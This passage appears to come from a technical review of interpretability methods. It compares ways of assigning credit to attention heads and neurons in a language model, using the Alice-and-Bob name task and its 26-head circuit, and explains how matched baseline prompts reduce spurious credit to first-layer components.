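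Methods that need less computation approximate the same idea. Saurez and colleagues distinguish a component's direct importance from its total importance, which includes its influence on later components. They estimate total importance by passing credit backward along the connections. Chen and colleagues start from direct logit attribution and trace the credit back from each component to those that supplied its input, holding the attention patterns and neuron activations fixed at their values in a single run. They tested this on the task with Alice and Bob, for which earlier researchers had used path patching to identify a circuit of 26 heads. In that circuit, some heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the name movers. Chen and colleagues found such heads among the sources of the name movers' queries every time, with a median rank of first, although the heads' direct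 contributions alone would not have revealed this role.

Passing credit upstream can also favor components that do nothing specific to the task. Chen and colleagues found that components in the first layer got high credit on every prompt. When they switched to matched prompts that removed the task, the known circuit components in the third to seventh layers appeared among the traced sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while those in the first layer appeared about as often as before. Using a matched prompt as the baseline should remove much of this credit, because a component that adds the same vector on both prompts has no change to pass on.
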